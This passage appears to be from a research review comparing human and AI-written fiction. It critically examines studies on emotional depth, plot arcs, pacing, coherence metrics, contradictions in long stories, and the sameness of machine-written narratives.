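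Barrett's idea of granularity, in which an emotionally precise person's feelings vary with events, suggests a test. Researchers could remove the sentences describing bodily sensations from several scenes in one story and ask readers to match them to the scenes. If readers couldn't, the character would be having the same feeling in different situations, such as a funeral and a missed train. Russell and colleagues did not run this test, and their single label per story can't show whether a character's feelings differ between scenes.

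### Access to characters' minds

On a 1-to-5 scale for how deeply the narration enters characters' inner lives, machine stories averaged 3.93 and human stories 3.67. The gap is small, but it goes against the idea that models can't write interiority. Few machine stories passed the question on inner life in the New Yorker comparison, but that question asked for a balance between inner life and outward action, so a story could fail by having too much inner life. That comparison also used models that were three years older.

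Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER in the Machine*, also found little difference in access. They took eight contrasts from the literary scholar Baruch Hochman and illustrated them with characters from Harry Potter:

| Contrast | Example of the first | Example of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised or natural | Dumbledore, the wise old man | Molly Weasley |
| Coherent or incoherent | Hermione Granger | Bellatrix Lestrange |
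| Whole or fragmentary | Harry Potter | Sirius Black |
| Literal or symbolic | Arthur Weasley | Dobby, who stands for innocence |
| Complex or simple | Professor Snape | Hagrid |
| Transparent or opaque | Luna Lovegood | Dumbledore |
| Changing or static | Neville Longbottom | Voldemort |
| Resolved or open | Fred Weasley | Draco Malfoy |

The human stories were 200 recent posts from the Reddit forum r/shortstories, divided equally among domestic fiction, romance, science fiction or fantasy, and suspense. Llama 3.3 70B derived a prompt from each one, and eight models wrote 4,400 stories from the prompts. Llama then classified every protagonist. The great majority in both groups were coherent, whole and transparent, so how clearly a reader can see into a character's mind did not distinguish human stories from machine ones.

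Transparency is one of the contrasts that Llama labelled poorly. On 100 stories that trained annotators had also labelled, its macro-F1 for transparency was 60 percent. The annotators called 85 of the 100 protagonists transparent, so always answering "transparent" would have scored about 46. Llama called 94 transparent, so it missed at least 9 of the 15 that the annotators considered opaque. If people write more opaque characters than models do, these errors could have hidden the difference. The match with the interiority scores makes that less likely, but a model produced those scores too.

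Another limit is that Brei and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini and seven open models from the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, most of them small and none recent. Models with 14 billion or more parameters produced nearly the same mix of characters as the smaller ones, which suggests that size alone doesn't change the mix. But the study can't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

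### Morals and stated themes

Narrators comment directly on the theme in 77 percent of the machine stories, but also in 52 percent of the human ones, which are by published authors, according to Russell and colleagues. Characters hold philosophical debates in 59 percent of the machine stories and 34 percent of the human ones. Both habits match what the experts disliked in the New Yorker comparison.

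Human authors present their protagonists' choices as morally ambiguous in 59 percent of stories, compared with 38 percent for models. Of the measurements here, this comes closest to measuring emotional complexity, but moral ambiguity is a different thing. A story can present a widow's choices as clearly right and still have her feel relief and grief at once.

Stories from earlier models also moralised. *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) compared 250 stories that American crowdworkers wrote in 2019 with 80 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in 2023. Each story continued one of two short prompts in which a human creates an artificial human and either the creator or another person falls in love with it. Nearly every machine story ended with a lesson, typically that love knows no boundaries. GPT-4's stories followed a template so closely that Beguš could outline it paragraph by paragraph, from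 the brilliant inventor in a bustling city to the encouraging final message.

Only the human writers wrote about loneliness (in 25 stories) and grief (in 11). In one story, David has a copy of Amy, who died in a fire. He buys the copy the clothes Amy used to wear, though he knows he will eventually have to face the loss. The copy is patient with him but can't bear feeling less real than the other people in his life. In a few hundred words, the amateur writer gives both characters mixed feelings that follow from their situation. Most of the crowdworkers did less well. Beguš found many of their stories unstructured, with thin characters, and judged the weaker ones comparable to the machine's.

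Beguš criticized the machine stories for telling readers about feelings instead of showing them. Three years later, Russell and colleagues found that machine stories showed feelings through the body and seldom named them. The models may have changed, perhaps by absorbing the common advice to show rather than tell. Differences in method could also explain the contrast. Beguš read 330 short stories on a single subject and judged their storytelling personally, while in the later study Gemini answered set questions about tens of thousands of long ones. Both studies found that the models tend to tell readers what a story means.

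### Mood in the setting

In the machine version of the scene with Ines, the flickering light and the smell of lilies convey some of the emotion. Russell and colleagues found this typical of machine stories. Settings mirrored characters' inner states more strongly in machine stories than in human ones (4.07 against 3.58 on the 1-to-5 scale), and smell was among the main senses in 82 percent of machine stories, compared with 57 percent of human stories.

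Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, measured the same tendency sentence by sentence. They took the first sentences of 1,000 English and 1,000 German works of fiction, mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and had four models continue each one for four chapters. A program sorted every sentence by how it treats space. Some sentences present "action space", which characters move through and use. Others present "perceived space", which characters sense and which creates a mood. The rest describe a view, give neutral description or involve no space.

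In the first 15 sentences, human authors devoted about 19 percent of their sentences to perceived space. GPT-4.1, the most extreme of the four models, devoted about 47 percent in English and 38 percent in German. One pair of openings begins with the hero of Frank Norris's *McTeague* (1899) going to Sunday dinner at a coffee-joint. In Norris's version, McTeague eats, buys a pitcher of beer, goes back to his office, takes off his shoes and falls asleep in his chair. In GPT-4.1's version, he stays at the table turning a fork, while the text describes "a sullen, unpolished grey" sky and the smells and murmurs of the room. Norris shows McTeague's blunt appetites through what he does, while GPT-4.1 creates atmosphere but hardly any character.

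All four models kept up the excess through all four chapters in English, but only GPT-4.1 did so consistently in German. The others mostly fell to the human level or below it. Rohrbacher and colleagues suspect that human raters reward atmospheric prose during post-training, but did not test this. The German result suggests that any such effect is weaker outside English.

Counting by sentence probably exaggerates the gap, because each sentence gets one label and the human authors' English sentences averaged 25 words, while the models' averaged 11 to 17. Norris's longest sentence in the passage is labeled action space, although it ends with a physical feeling, McTeague "crop-full, stupid, and warm". A model that put the action in one sentence and the warmth in the next would get a label for each. The age of the human books matters less than it might seem, since the researchers found no steady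 trend in these categories across the period, but they had no contemporary fiction to compare.

### Plot, time and endings

Machine plots were tidier than human ones, and their main characters were more in charge:

| Feature | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| The resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
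| Continuity of cause and effect (1–5) | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| Flashbacks and flash-forwards (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.31 |
| Jumps in time (1–5) | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| How far a surprise changes the meaning of earlier scenes (1–5) | 3.28 | 2.95 |

Russell and colleagues emphasise that human authors depart from chronological order, but human and machine stories differ modestly in how they handle time, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Human stories averaged below the midpoint on both flashbacks and time jumps. Most published short stories are fairly linear too. Questions about time were worse at separating the two groups than questions about any other aspect, reaching only 62 percent when used alone.

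In the paper's table, human stories average 0.67 on a scale for breaking the fourth wall by addressing the reader, and machine stories average 0.39. The paper's text mistakenly gives these scores as percentages. Human authors do address the reader more, but the paper doesn't show in how many stories.

Brei and colleagues also found this difference in endings. More than half of the protagonists in their machine-written stories had a resolved story, while more than half of those in human-written stories were left open. Machine characters were also more likely to change during the story, typically to a better mood. Llama labelled these two features more accurately than the rest, with macro-F1 scores of 75 percent for closure and 84 percent for change. The two studies' agreement on endings is useful because one compared published authors with recent models, the other compared Reddit users with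 older models, and they used different models for labelling.

Characters who grow and reach acceptance seem to have depth, and teachers of writing often ask for them. This becomes a problem when nearly every character does it. The husband in Carver's "Cathedral" changes at the end, but the woman in Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants" only says "I feel fine". A writer whose characters always reached a resolution would never write Hemingway's ending.

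### Rare stories and typical ones

Russell and colleagues measured how unusual each story was by treating the answers about it as coordinates in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A story's rarity is its average distance from its 25 nearest neighbours, expressed as a percentile. Human stories averaged the 71st percentile and machine stories the 49th (d = 0.83). Among the six versions from each prompt, the human one was the rarest 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent expected by chance.

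Part of this gap comes from the design. Five of every six stories in the space are machine-written, so a story that resembles machine fiction will have many close neighbours. If five people and one model had answered each prompt, the model's stories might have looked more unusual. Human authors do seem to vary moderately more on a measurement that doesn't depend on the mixture in this way. Human stories lay about 21 percent farther from the average human story than machine stories did from the average for their own model.

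The human and machine stories also overlap a great deal. The rarest 1 percent of the test stories consisted of 42 human and 41 machine ones. The researchers' use of rarity as a stand-in for originality is also doubtful, since a story can be rare because it is a mess.

The models have habits of their own. A program that had to name the author of each story, choosing among a human and the five models, reached a macro-F1 of 68.4 percent without style cues:

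- Claude's events escalate less than any other author's, and its narrative voice is the most uniform. It likes epilogues and avoids dreams.
- GPT builds plots on gossip and rumour (in 64 percent of its stories, against 44 to 55 percent for the others). Its narrators often look back over many years, and its reconciliations are often partial or ambiguous.
- Gemini writes the tidiest endings, in the bleakest settings.
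- DeepSeek supplies important background early, where other authors hold it back.
- Kimi has almost no distinctive habits, and the program found it the hardest to identify.

GPT's ambiguous reconciliations show that an average across five models can hide one that behaves differently. For someone interested in mixed feelings, GPT's habit may be the most promising on the list.

### Editing the prose

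Light editing left these habits largely intact, which suggests they are not only a matter of surface style. The researchers took 278 stories by Gemini and had Gemini rewrite passages with clichés, purple prose, needless explanation and similar faults, guided by 25 examples from professional writers. The program trained on narrative questions scored 95.5 percent on the original stories and 93.9 percent on the edited ones.

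Polishing sentences left the plots and characters much as they were, but the test covered only one model, editing its own work in short passages. Russell and colleagues did not run it on models trained on an author's complete works, the kind whose prose MFA judges came to prefer over human writing. The test therefore doesn't show whether such training also changes how a model handles character or endings.

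### What the prompts ask for

The models worked from summaries of finished stories that the human authors had written without one. Sharing a premise makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because any remaining difference lies in what each writer did with it. But a paragraph-long summary usually describes one main line of action. If the original had a subplot, a shuffled timeline or a quotation from another book, the summary probably left it out, and a model that follows its instructions won't add it.

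The prompts may also encourage the habits that the researchers then count. Their sample prompt concerns the forensic scientist Temperance Brennan, whose work on burned remains ends up "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". That line gives a model a theme, a change of heart and an inner resolution, so its story is likely to include them. A fairer test would give the same prompts to human writers who hadn't read the originals. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the gap in stated themes comes from the models rather than the summaries used as prompts.

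The stories also differed in length. Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi were supposed to match the human stories, which averaged about 6,400 words, but wrote only about 3,000. Shorter stories have less room for subplots and changes of place. When the researchers compared human and machine stories of equal length, their program told them apart just as well, so length doesn't explain the overall result. The researchers didn't adjust the percentages for particular features for length. However, Claude and GPT wrote stories at least as long as the human ones on average, and the researchers kept only features on which all five models were fairly similar.

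The human stories vary in age and include work by Poe, Dickens and Conan Doyle, whose narrators address the reader and name feelings more freely than most present-day narrators do. The inclusion of older fiction could therefore explain some of the human writers' preference for naming emotions.

### When a difference is a fault

None of these measurements shows that the human habit is better. Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants" takes place at one station, in one stretch of time, with no subplot or flashbacks, so its plot and use of time would group it with the machine stories. Its theme is unstated, its ending is open and its emotions appear only in what the characters say and do, which would group it firmly with the human ones. "Mrs. Dalloway" goes deep into its characters' minds and describes their world in dense sensory detail, both of which are more typical of machine stories.

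A habit in machine stories is more likely to be a fault if skilled readers object to it without having seen counts of how often it appears. The New Yorker judges complained in 2023 of both stated themes and tidy moral endings, though Sears and Weisberg suspect that general readers may like stated themes. The rating studies don't show similar objections to linear plots. Feeling shown through the body is a less clear case. A single tightening chest is ordinary good prose, and a reader of one story might never notice the habit, but someone who reads twenty will.

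## Plot, emotional arc and coherence

In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured when a story's crisis arrives and how the main character's mood changes before it, neither of which shows up in counts of subplots and flashbacks. Later work on the pacing of machine-written stories followed their approach.

The researchers collected titles, genres and synopses from Wikipedia's pages on English-language films of the 2020s. They dropped the best-known films (those with long pages) because GPT-4 might have seen their plots in training, which left 819. They disguised the titles, names and opening situations, then had GPT-4 write its own synopsis from each title, opening and genre. Sixteen annotators, who had studied English or had experience in analysing stories, labelled 440 of the synopses, and three of them read each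 one. The synopses averaged about 700 words and 38 sentences.

### Seven arcs and five turning points

A story arc is the course of the main character's fortunes. The annotators chose among seven, which go back to shapes that the novelist Kurt Vonnegut described:

| Arc | Course of the character's fortunes |
|---|---|
| Rags to Riches | Gradual rise |
| Riches to Rags | Gradual fall |
| Man in a Hole | Fall, then rise |
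| Double Man in a Hole | Fall and rise, twice |
| Icarus | Rise, then sharp fall |
| Cinderella | Rise, fall, then large rise |
| Oedipus | Fall, rise, then large fall |

They also marked the sentence where each of five turning points occurs. These are the opportunity that starts the plot, the change of plans that sets the main goal, the point of no return, the major setback and the climax.

Tian and colleagues report that annotators agreed on turning points with a rank correlation of 0.90 and on arcs with a kappa of 0.62. The 0.90 probably overstates their agreement, because turning points come in nearly the same order in every story, which alone raises a rank correlation. People who tried to find the exact sentence the experts had labeled succeeded 47 percent of the time.

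### How the emotional curve is computed

The third measurement tracks the valence (pleasantness) and arousal (intensity) of the main character's feelings, sentence by sentence.

1. GPT-4 identifies the main character.
2. For each sentence, GPT-4 supplies three adjectives for what that character feels at that point.
3. A program looks up each adjective in a dictionary of people's ratings, which gives words a valence and an arousal from 0 to 1.
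4. The program averages the three adjectives.
5. It places the result at the sentence's relative position in the story, draws a smooth curve through the points, and averages the curves of many stories.

Suppose the nineteenth of 38 sentences is "Mara learns that her brother has sold the farm", and GPT-4 gives the words "shocked", "betrayed" and "furious". If the dictionary rates their arousal at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the arousal curve would be at 0.8 halfway through the story.

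Averaging valence hides mixed feelings. A man who feels both relief and grief at his father's funeral gets one high score and one low one, which average out to about the same score as a bored man's. The curve also tracks the character's feelings rather than the reader's, though Tian and colleagues read it as suspense. If a murderer is hiding in the heroine's kitchen and she doesn't know, the reader is tense but the curve shows her as relaxed.

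### Early climaxes and missing falls

GPT-4 placed the first three turning points about where the human synopses did. It placed the major setback and the climax too early, so it introduced the worst trouble briefly and resolved it quickly. Its synopses had lower arousal throughout and higher valence than the human ones, and both gaps widened from the midpoint on.

The arcs differed more. Riches to Rags made up 14.6 percent of the human plots and 1.3 percent of GPT-4's, which is about three synopses if the 440 were split evenly. Oedipus made up 9.3 percent of the human plots and 1.7 percent of GPT-4's, while Rags to Riches made up 4.4 and 13.0 percent. Man in a Hole, the most common human arc, accounted for more than half of GPT-4's plots. One annotator complained that the writers seemed "unwilling to put characters in real risk" and settled conflicts by having characters talk them out.

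GPT-4 wrote all the machine plots that the annotators read, so the cheerfulness may be partly specific to GPT-4, though Tian and colleagues expect other models to share it. *Spoiler Alert* found the same early release of tension with a different method. It generates 100 possible endings at every sentence boundary and measures tension by how unpredictable they are, so a story has little tension left once the endings all agree. Models prompted without examples settled the outcome too soon, and the paper calls their stories polished but flat.

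### Planning the plot in the prompt

Tian and colleagues then tested whether a better plan would help. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote an outline and expanded it into a story. In a second version, the outline had to mark the point of no return, the major setback and the climax, with definitions of each. In a third, the researchers replaced the model's setback and climax with ones from a human plot. Annotators ranked the three stories, in what the percentages suggest were 89 rankings:

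| Ranked best for | Plain outline | Outline with the model's turning points | Outline with human turning points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspense | 7.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Stirring emotion | 14.6% | 39.3% | 48.3% |
| Overall | 13.5% | 43.8% | 44.9% |

The "over 40%" improvement in the paper's abstract seems to be a difference in percentage points (48.3 minus 7.9), so it doesn't mean the stories were 40 percent better. The human turning points did little better than the model's own, though they were usually more compelling. Inserting a human-written climax into GPT-4's plot sometimes made the plot illogical, because nothing earlier had prepared for it.

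In the other experiment, the prompt named an arc and described its rises and falls. GPT-4 produced the requested arc 54 percent of the time on average, ranging from 71 percent for Man in a Hole to 33 percent for Cinderella and Riches to Rags. Tian and colleagues think the model struggles with unhappy plots and with complicated ones. Neither explanation fits all the figures, because GPT-4 produced Oedipus, which is both unhappy and complicated, 64 percent of the time, and did poorly on Riches to Rags, which is a simple fall. Annotators still found the sets of stories with assigned arcs more diverse in 68 percent of comparisons, against 23 percent for the plain outlines, but there were only about 22 comparisons.

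### What a synopsis leaves out

Film synopses describe events but seldom how characters react to them, so they can show where GPT-4 places a climax but not whether it could write one. A synopsis of "Hills Like White Elephants", for example, might read: "A man and a woman wait for a train and discuss an operation. She says that she feels fine." None of the seven arcs fits it, and the adjectives would probably be mild.

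Pacing is also a doubtful measure here. The position of the climax in a Wikipedia synopsis depends on how many sentences a volunteer wrote about the last act, not on how long that act lasts on screen. The human synopses also summarise finished films, while GPT-4 was inventing its plots as it summarised them.

*Narrative Flattening* (2026) cut human-written stories, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, at four points and had models from successive stages of the same training continue them. After post-training, the models' continuations varied less in theme, feeling and style than the human continuations.

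*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) measured the reader's suspense instead of the character's arousal. A small OpenAI model read each story up to a given point and rated the suspense from 0 to 100. When its ratings of two continuations differed by more than 20 points, most human readers agreed with its choice in 94 of 114 cases. Differences of less than 10 points meant little.

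They then trained a second model on the suspense curves of human stories, mostly fairy tales and other older fiction, to predict how tense the next passage should be. GPT-5.5 wrote six versions of the passage, and the program kept the one closest to the target. In this test and a parallel one with stand-up comedy, the method brought the curves 12 to 35 percent closer to the human ones, with little loss of coherence. So without guidance, even a recent model was some way from human pacing. In the comedy test, an unguided model put a punchline in nearly every passage, while the human comedian took time to set one up. Li and colleagues also trained a model directly on the text of the human stories. Its pacing sometimes improved, but its coherence scores fell by up to 30 percent.

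### A score for coherence

Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs Vision-Language Models*, built a Narrative Coherence Score from five measurements that need no judge's opinion. People and five models wrote stories for the same 60 sequences of film stills, with one passage per picture. The components are:

- **Coreference**: the average number of times a story mentions each recurring person or thing, divided by the number of such people and things. A story that keeps returning to a few characters scores high.
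- **Variety of links**: the number of different relations between neighbouring passages (such as cause, contrast or sequence in time), divided by the number of relations.
- **Topic switching**: the share of neighbouring passages that have different topics.
- **Character persistence**: the share of neighbouring passages that both mention a character, divided by the stretch of story between the character's first and last mention.
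- **Character grounding**: how well mentions of characters follow their appearances in the pictures, divided by how well the whole text matches the pictures.

A formula converts each result to a common scale, and the score is the average of the five. A second version uses the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product), which lowers the score more when a story does badly on any one component.

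| | Humans | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variety of links | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Topic switching | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Character persistence | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Character grounding | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
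| **Score (average)** | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| **Score (geometric mean)** | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

The human lead over every model is statistically significant on the plain average, but only the leads over Claude and Llama are significant on the geometric mean. The gap between humans and GPT-4o is small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.3, compared with about 0.7 for Claude.

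These numbers may not measure coherence. Topic switching contributes more than any other component to the human lead over GPT-4o, and many readers would call a story that keeps changing the subject less coherent. If staying on topic raised the score instead (one minus each figure in that row), GPT-4o would lead the human writers slightly, 0.54 to 0.53.

The persistence formula can give a character who disappears early a higher score than one who appears in nearly every passage. In a story of six passages, a character who appears only in the first two scores 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1 before rescaling, while a heroine who appears in all but the fourth scores 0.6 ÷ 1 = 0.6.

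The human stories were also much shorter, about 76 words against 177 for the models, and longer stories tend to include more people and things. When Ilinykh and colleagues gave new writers and the models a more detailed prompt, the human stories grew to about 165 words. The human score fell to 0.48 and the gap with GPT-4o shrank from 0.04 to 0.01, though that narrowing could be due to chance.

The human writers linked passages by cause more often than any of the models, which mostly relied on "and then". This finding doesn't depend on the formula. In a story about a classroom, GPT-4o opens by describing the picture, in which Reese "eagerly raises her hand". One human version starts with her character, "Reese was in it to win it", which gives her a reason to raise her hand.

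The same study found human stories harder for models to predict, as measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that a model was as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Qwen's perplexity averaged about 14 on the human stories and between 3 and 4 on those by models. Lappin, who worked on the study, concludes in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) that human narrative is both less predictable and more cohesive, and that this may reflect deeper understanding. The finding on predictability is solid, though unsurprising because a language model was doing the predicting. The claim about cohesion relies on a score that improves when a story changes the subject.

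### Contradictions in longer stories

A writer has little chance to forget details in a story of 76 or 177 words. For *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to write 8,000 to 10,000 words for each of 2,000 prompts. They then used a checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini to look for 19 kinds of contradiction, such as a patient whose medical file and identity card have different names.

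| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 |

GPT-5 averaged about one detected error in every eleven stories, and Claude about one in every three. Most errors concerned facts and dates. Contradictions about a character's memory, knowledge or abilities were rare, at 0.017 per 10,000 words for Claude. Models typically established a fact in the first third of a story and contradicted it around the middle. Contradictions about geography came, on average, 31 percent of the story's length after the original fact, while slips in point of view came within about 5 percent.

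In a test on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, the checker found 55 percent of the errors, so the true rates are probably higher than the table's. Two professional web novelists found only 17 percent, though they read all 200 stories in two days. Contradictions that professionals mostly miss when reading quickly may not spoil the story for many readers.

Li and colleagues didn't run the checker on human stories, which can also contain contradictions. Conan Doyle, for example, gave Dr Watson's war wound two different locations. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) compared human originals with versions written by models, using a Claude model to detect plot holes. The detector flagged 31 percent of a set of fairy tales and 45 percent or more of the models' summaries of them. In another set, it flagged 14 percent of the originals and between 27 and 53 percent of the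 models' modern retellings. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep and he chases the prince. A model's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon chases the prince while still supposed to be asleep.

Some of the flags are false alarms, since the detector was right only 74 percent of the time on short stories and 60 percent on longer ones. It could also mistake bluffing characters and fairy-tale magic for errors. But the dragon is a real error. It casts some doubt on synopses as evidence, because shortening a plot can introduce errors.

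*ConWriter* (2026) found that some models made fewer consistency errors per word in stories four times as long. It also found that storing a story's facts, then checking and repairing the text during writing, reduced errors more reliably than plain prompting did.

Ten thousand words is far short of a novel, and none of the 19 error types covers repetition or a character whose feelings drift without cause. *The AI-Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026) reports early results from what Elkins describes as one of the first studies of complete machine-written novels. The same model produced markedly different fiction depending on the prompts and workflow, so a weakness in one novel may come from how someone used the model.

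Reading tests give indirect evidence of how well models handle long plots. In a 2024 benchmark that Elkins cites, models judged claims about a novel correctly 59.8 percent of the time when one sentence from the book was enough to check the claim, and 41.6 percent of the time when checking it required the whole book. Those models are old now, and a model may be better at writing a long plot than at checking one.

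### Three meanings of coherence

Researchers use "coherence" to mean several things. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) lists continuity, consistency and cohesion as variants of plot coherence. Three meanings are worth distinguishing for emotional fiction, and the scene with Ines and the visitors' book can illustrate them.

- **Absence of contradiction.** If Ines stopped visiting in spring, a later chapter can't have her at her mother's bedside in June.
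- **Tight causation.** The nurse mentions the empty pages to Ines's father, he confronts her, and she drives to the home that night.
- **Emotion that follows from events.** Her shame comes from the nurse's kindness, and it doesn't lift until something in the story could lift it.

Suppose that after months of avoidance and lying, Ines arrives, her mother squeezes her hand, and she feels at peace. The facts are consistent and every event has a cause, but one squeeze doesn't account for her peace. A contradiction checker or a measure of cause and effect would miss this problem. The emotional-coherence score in Wang and Zhou's SAGE system is meant to detect it.

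Elkins argues that tight causation isn't enough even for plot, because events in good fiction should surprise the reader when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards. Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth Bennet, but Austen had already planted Wickham's evasiveness. Elkins hypothesizes that a model that writes straight through has to plant such a clue before it has settled what the clue is for, and can't go back. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model choosing rhymes does plan ahead, but only over a line or two of verse. GPT-4's gains from marking its turning points in advance are consistent with Elkins's hypothesis.

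These distinctions explain how a tidier story can score worse. Russell and colleagues report that machine plots have tighter chains of cause and effect and fewer loose ends than published human stories. Such a plot has few dates and places to get wrong, so a contradiction checker should find few errors in it. But staying on one topic would lower its Narrative Coherence Score, and its arousal curve would drop if the crisis came early and passed quickly. A mystery that starts at the funeral and works backwards through decades might score well for variety and tension, but the checker might count its final twist as an error, since Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a deliberate reversal from a mistake.

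Emotional depth depends most on whether characters' feelings follow from events, but almost nobody has measured this in long fiction. Stephen Marche wrote the novella *Death of an Author* (2023) with AI, and a review quoted by Elkins describes an "eerie placidity that prevails even when something eventful or alarming is happening". A book can read this way even if it contains no contradictions.

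## Similarity among machine-written stories

In Kafka's short story "Give It Up", a man hurrying to the station in an unfamiliar town asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the story up to the policeman's answer and had it write 100 endings. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. A bakery is a landmark in 16. Each ending is plausible on its own, but a reader who goes through twenty will find nearly the same helpful policeman in each.

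Judging stories one at a time can't reveal how similar they are to each other. A hundred machine-written stories could each pass for a person's work and still vary much less than a hundred stories by different people.

### Repeated plot elements

To measure the repetition, Xu and colleagues cut each story into segments of 30 or 50 words. They had a model continue the story 20 times from each point, and GPT-4 checked which continuations contained an event like the one in a later segment. If p is the share that did, the segment gets −ln p for that point, and its score is a weighted average over the earlier points. The earliest points count most, because an event that the model produces before the plot has led up to it is probably a habit.

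An event that appears in half of the continuations scores 0.7, and one that appears in only 1 of 20 scores 3.0. Judging by the published examples, an event that never appears seems to score 13.8, so a story's average depends mostly on how many of its events the model never produced.

Human stories scored well above those by GPT-4 and Llama 3 on both of the study's sources, Reddit fiction and summaries of television episodes. The two models also shared plot elements. Llama 3's scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points when GPT-4 wrote the continuations used to score its stories, while human stories scored more than 6 points above Llama 3's. The scores correlated moderately (0.55) with four people's ratings of how surprising each segment was.

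The comparison favors human stories, though, because the score measures how far a story departs from what a model would write. A person's story could score high even if people repeat one another as much as models do. A fair test would compare human stories with other human stories written from the same premise.

### A "mean" narrative

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, made that comparison. They took 44 premises from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, along with human stories of 200 to 300 words that had at least 100 upvotes. To limit copying, they paired human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. Ten models wrote two stories for each premise. Four were leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5), three were mid-sized open models, and three were versions of the small open model OLMo 3 from successive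 stages of post-training.

The judges read three stories written from the same premise, a reference and two candidates, and decided which candidate was more similar to the reference. They compared themes, events and outcomes, and ignored style, setting and names. A group of annotators in India and another in Nigeria judged the same 100 sets and agreed on 86 percent of them. Random guessing would produce 50 percent agreement.

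| Reference story | Candidates | How often annotators chose the machine story |
|---|---|---|
| By a model | A human story and one by a different model | 91.1% (28 sets) |
| By a model | A human story and another by the same model | 100% (7 sets) |
| By a person | A human story and a machine story | 72.7% (11 sets) |

The last row is the most surprising, because a person's story usually resembled a machine's more than another person's. It rests on only 11 sets, so the researchers used automatic methods to judge many more. In one, GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, events and outcome, and a program compared the summaries. This method agreed with the annotators 82 percent of the time. Over 53,240 sets, it paired a human reference story with the other human story only 30.8 percent of the time. When a model wrote the reference, the method chose the human story in 9.2 to 16.8 percent of cases.

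Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that leading models converge on a generic "mean" narrative. Averaging explains why such a story would do well in this test. If stories were points on a map, the average squared distance between two randomly chosen human stories would be twice the average squared distance from a human story to their centre. A story at the centre is therefore usually closer to a given human story than another human story is. Such a story develops the premise in the most expected way, and it needn't have any of the qualities that make the human stories good.

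When GPT-5 judged the sets directly, it matched human references with the human candidate half the time in the group of small OLMo models, but only 6.8 percent of the time in the group of leading models. The OLMo stories resembled one another but were not near the centre of the human stories.

Two features of the design may exaggerate the contrast. Reddit readers had upvoted every human story, and they may reward unusual responses to a premise. The comparison of a model with itself also has no human equivalent, because the two human stories for each premise came from different people. One person answering the same premise twice might be repetitive too. The comparison between different models avoids the second problem, and in that comparison annotators still chose the machine story 91.1 percent of the time.

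Asking the models for variety helped little. The researchers had the models in each group take turns, showed each one all the earlier machine stories and told it to write something as different as possible. Each model's stories became less alike, but machine stories remained much closer to one another than to human ones. The researchers also varied temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, but only on the OLMo models. This made a noticeable difference only for the version from the earliest stage of post-training.

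*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that varying genre, style, tone and names significantly increases variety without reducing quality. Thennal D K and Hatzel's annotators were told to ignore style and names, so a method could increase variety by the first paper's measure and still leave the underlying plots much the same.

### How much the prompt explains

Two stories written from the same premise are similar partly because they start from the same situation. Xu and colleagues found that premises that led to predictable machine stories also tended to lead to predictable human stories, with a correlation of 0.48 for GPT-4.

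For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four small current models write 20,000 stories from requests such as "Write a story", which limited the prompt's influence. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 percent of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5 percent, and 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words that the models favoured. "Elias" was about 900 times as common as in a collection of contemporary novels. The 11 words were also uncommon in the training data that Hamilton and Mimno could inspect. Only 3.8 percent of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data contained any of them. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content towards a few safe stories, but they haven't tested this.

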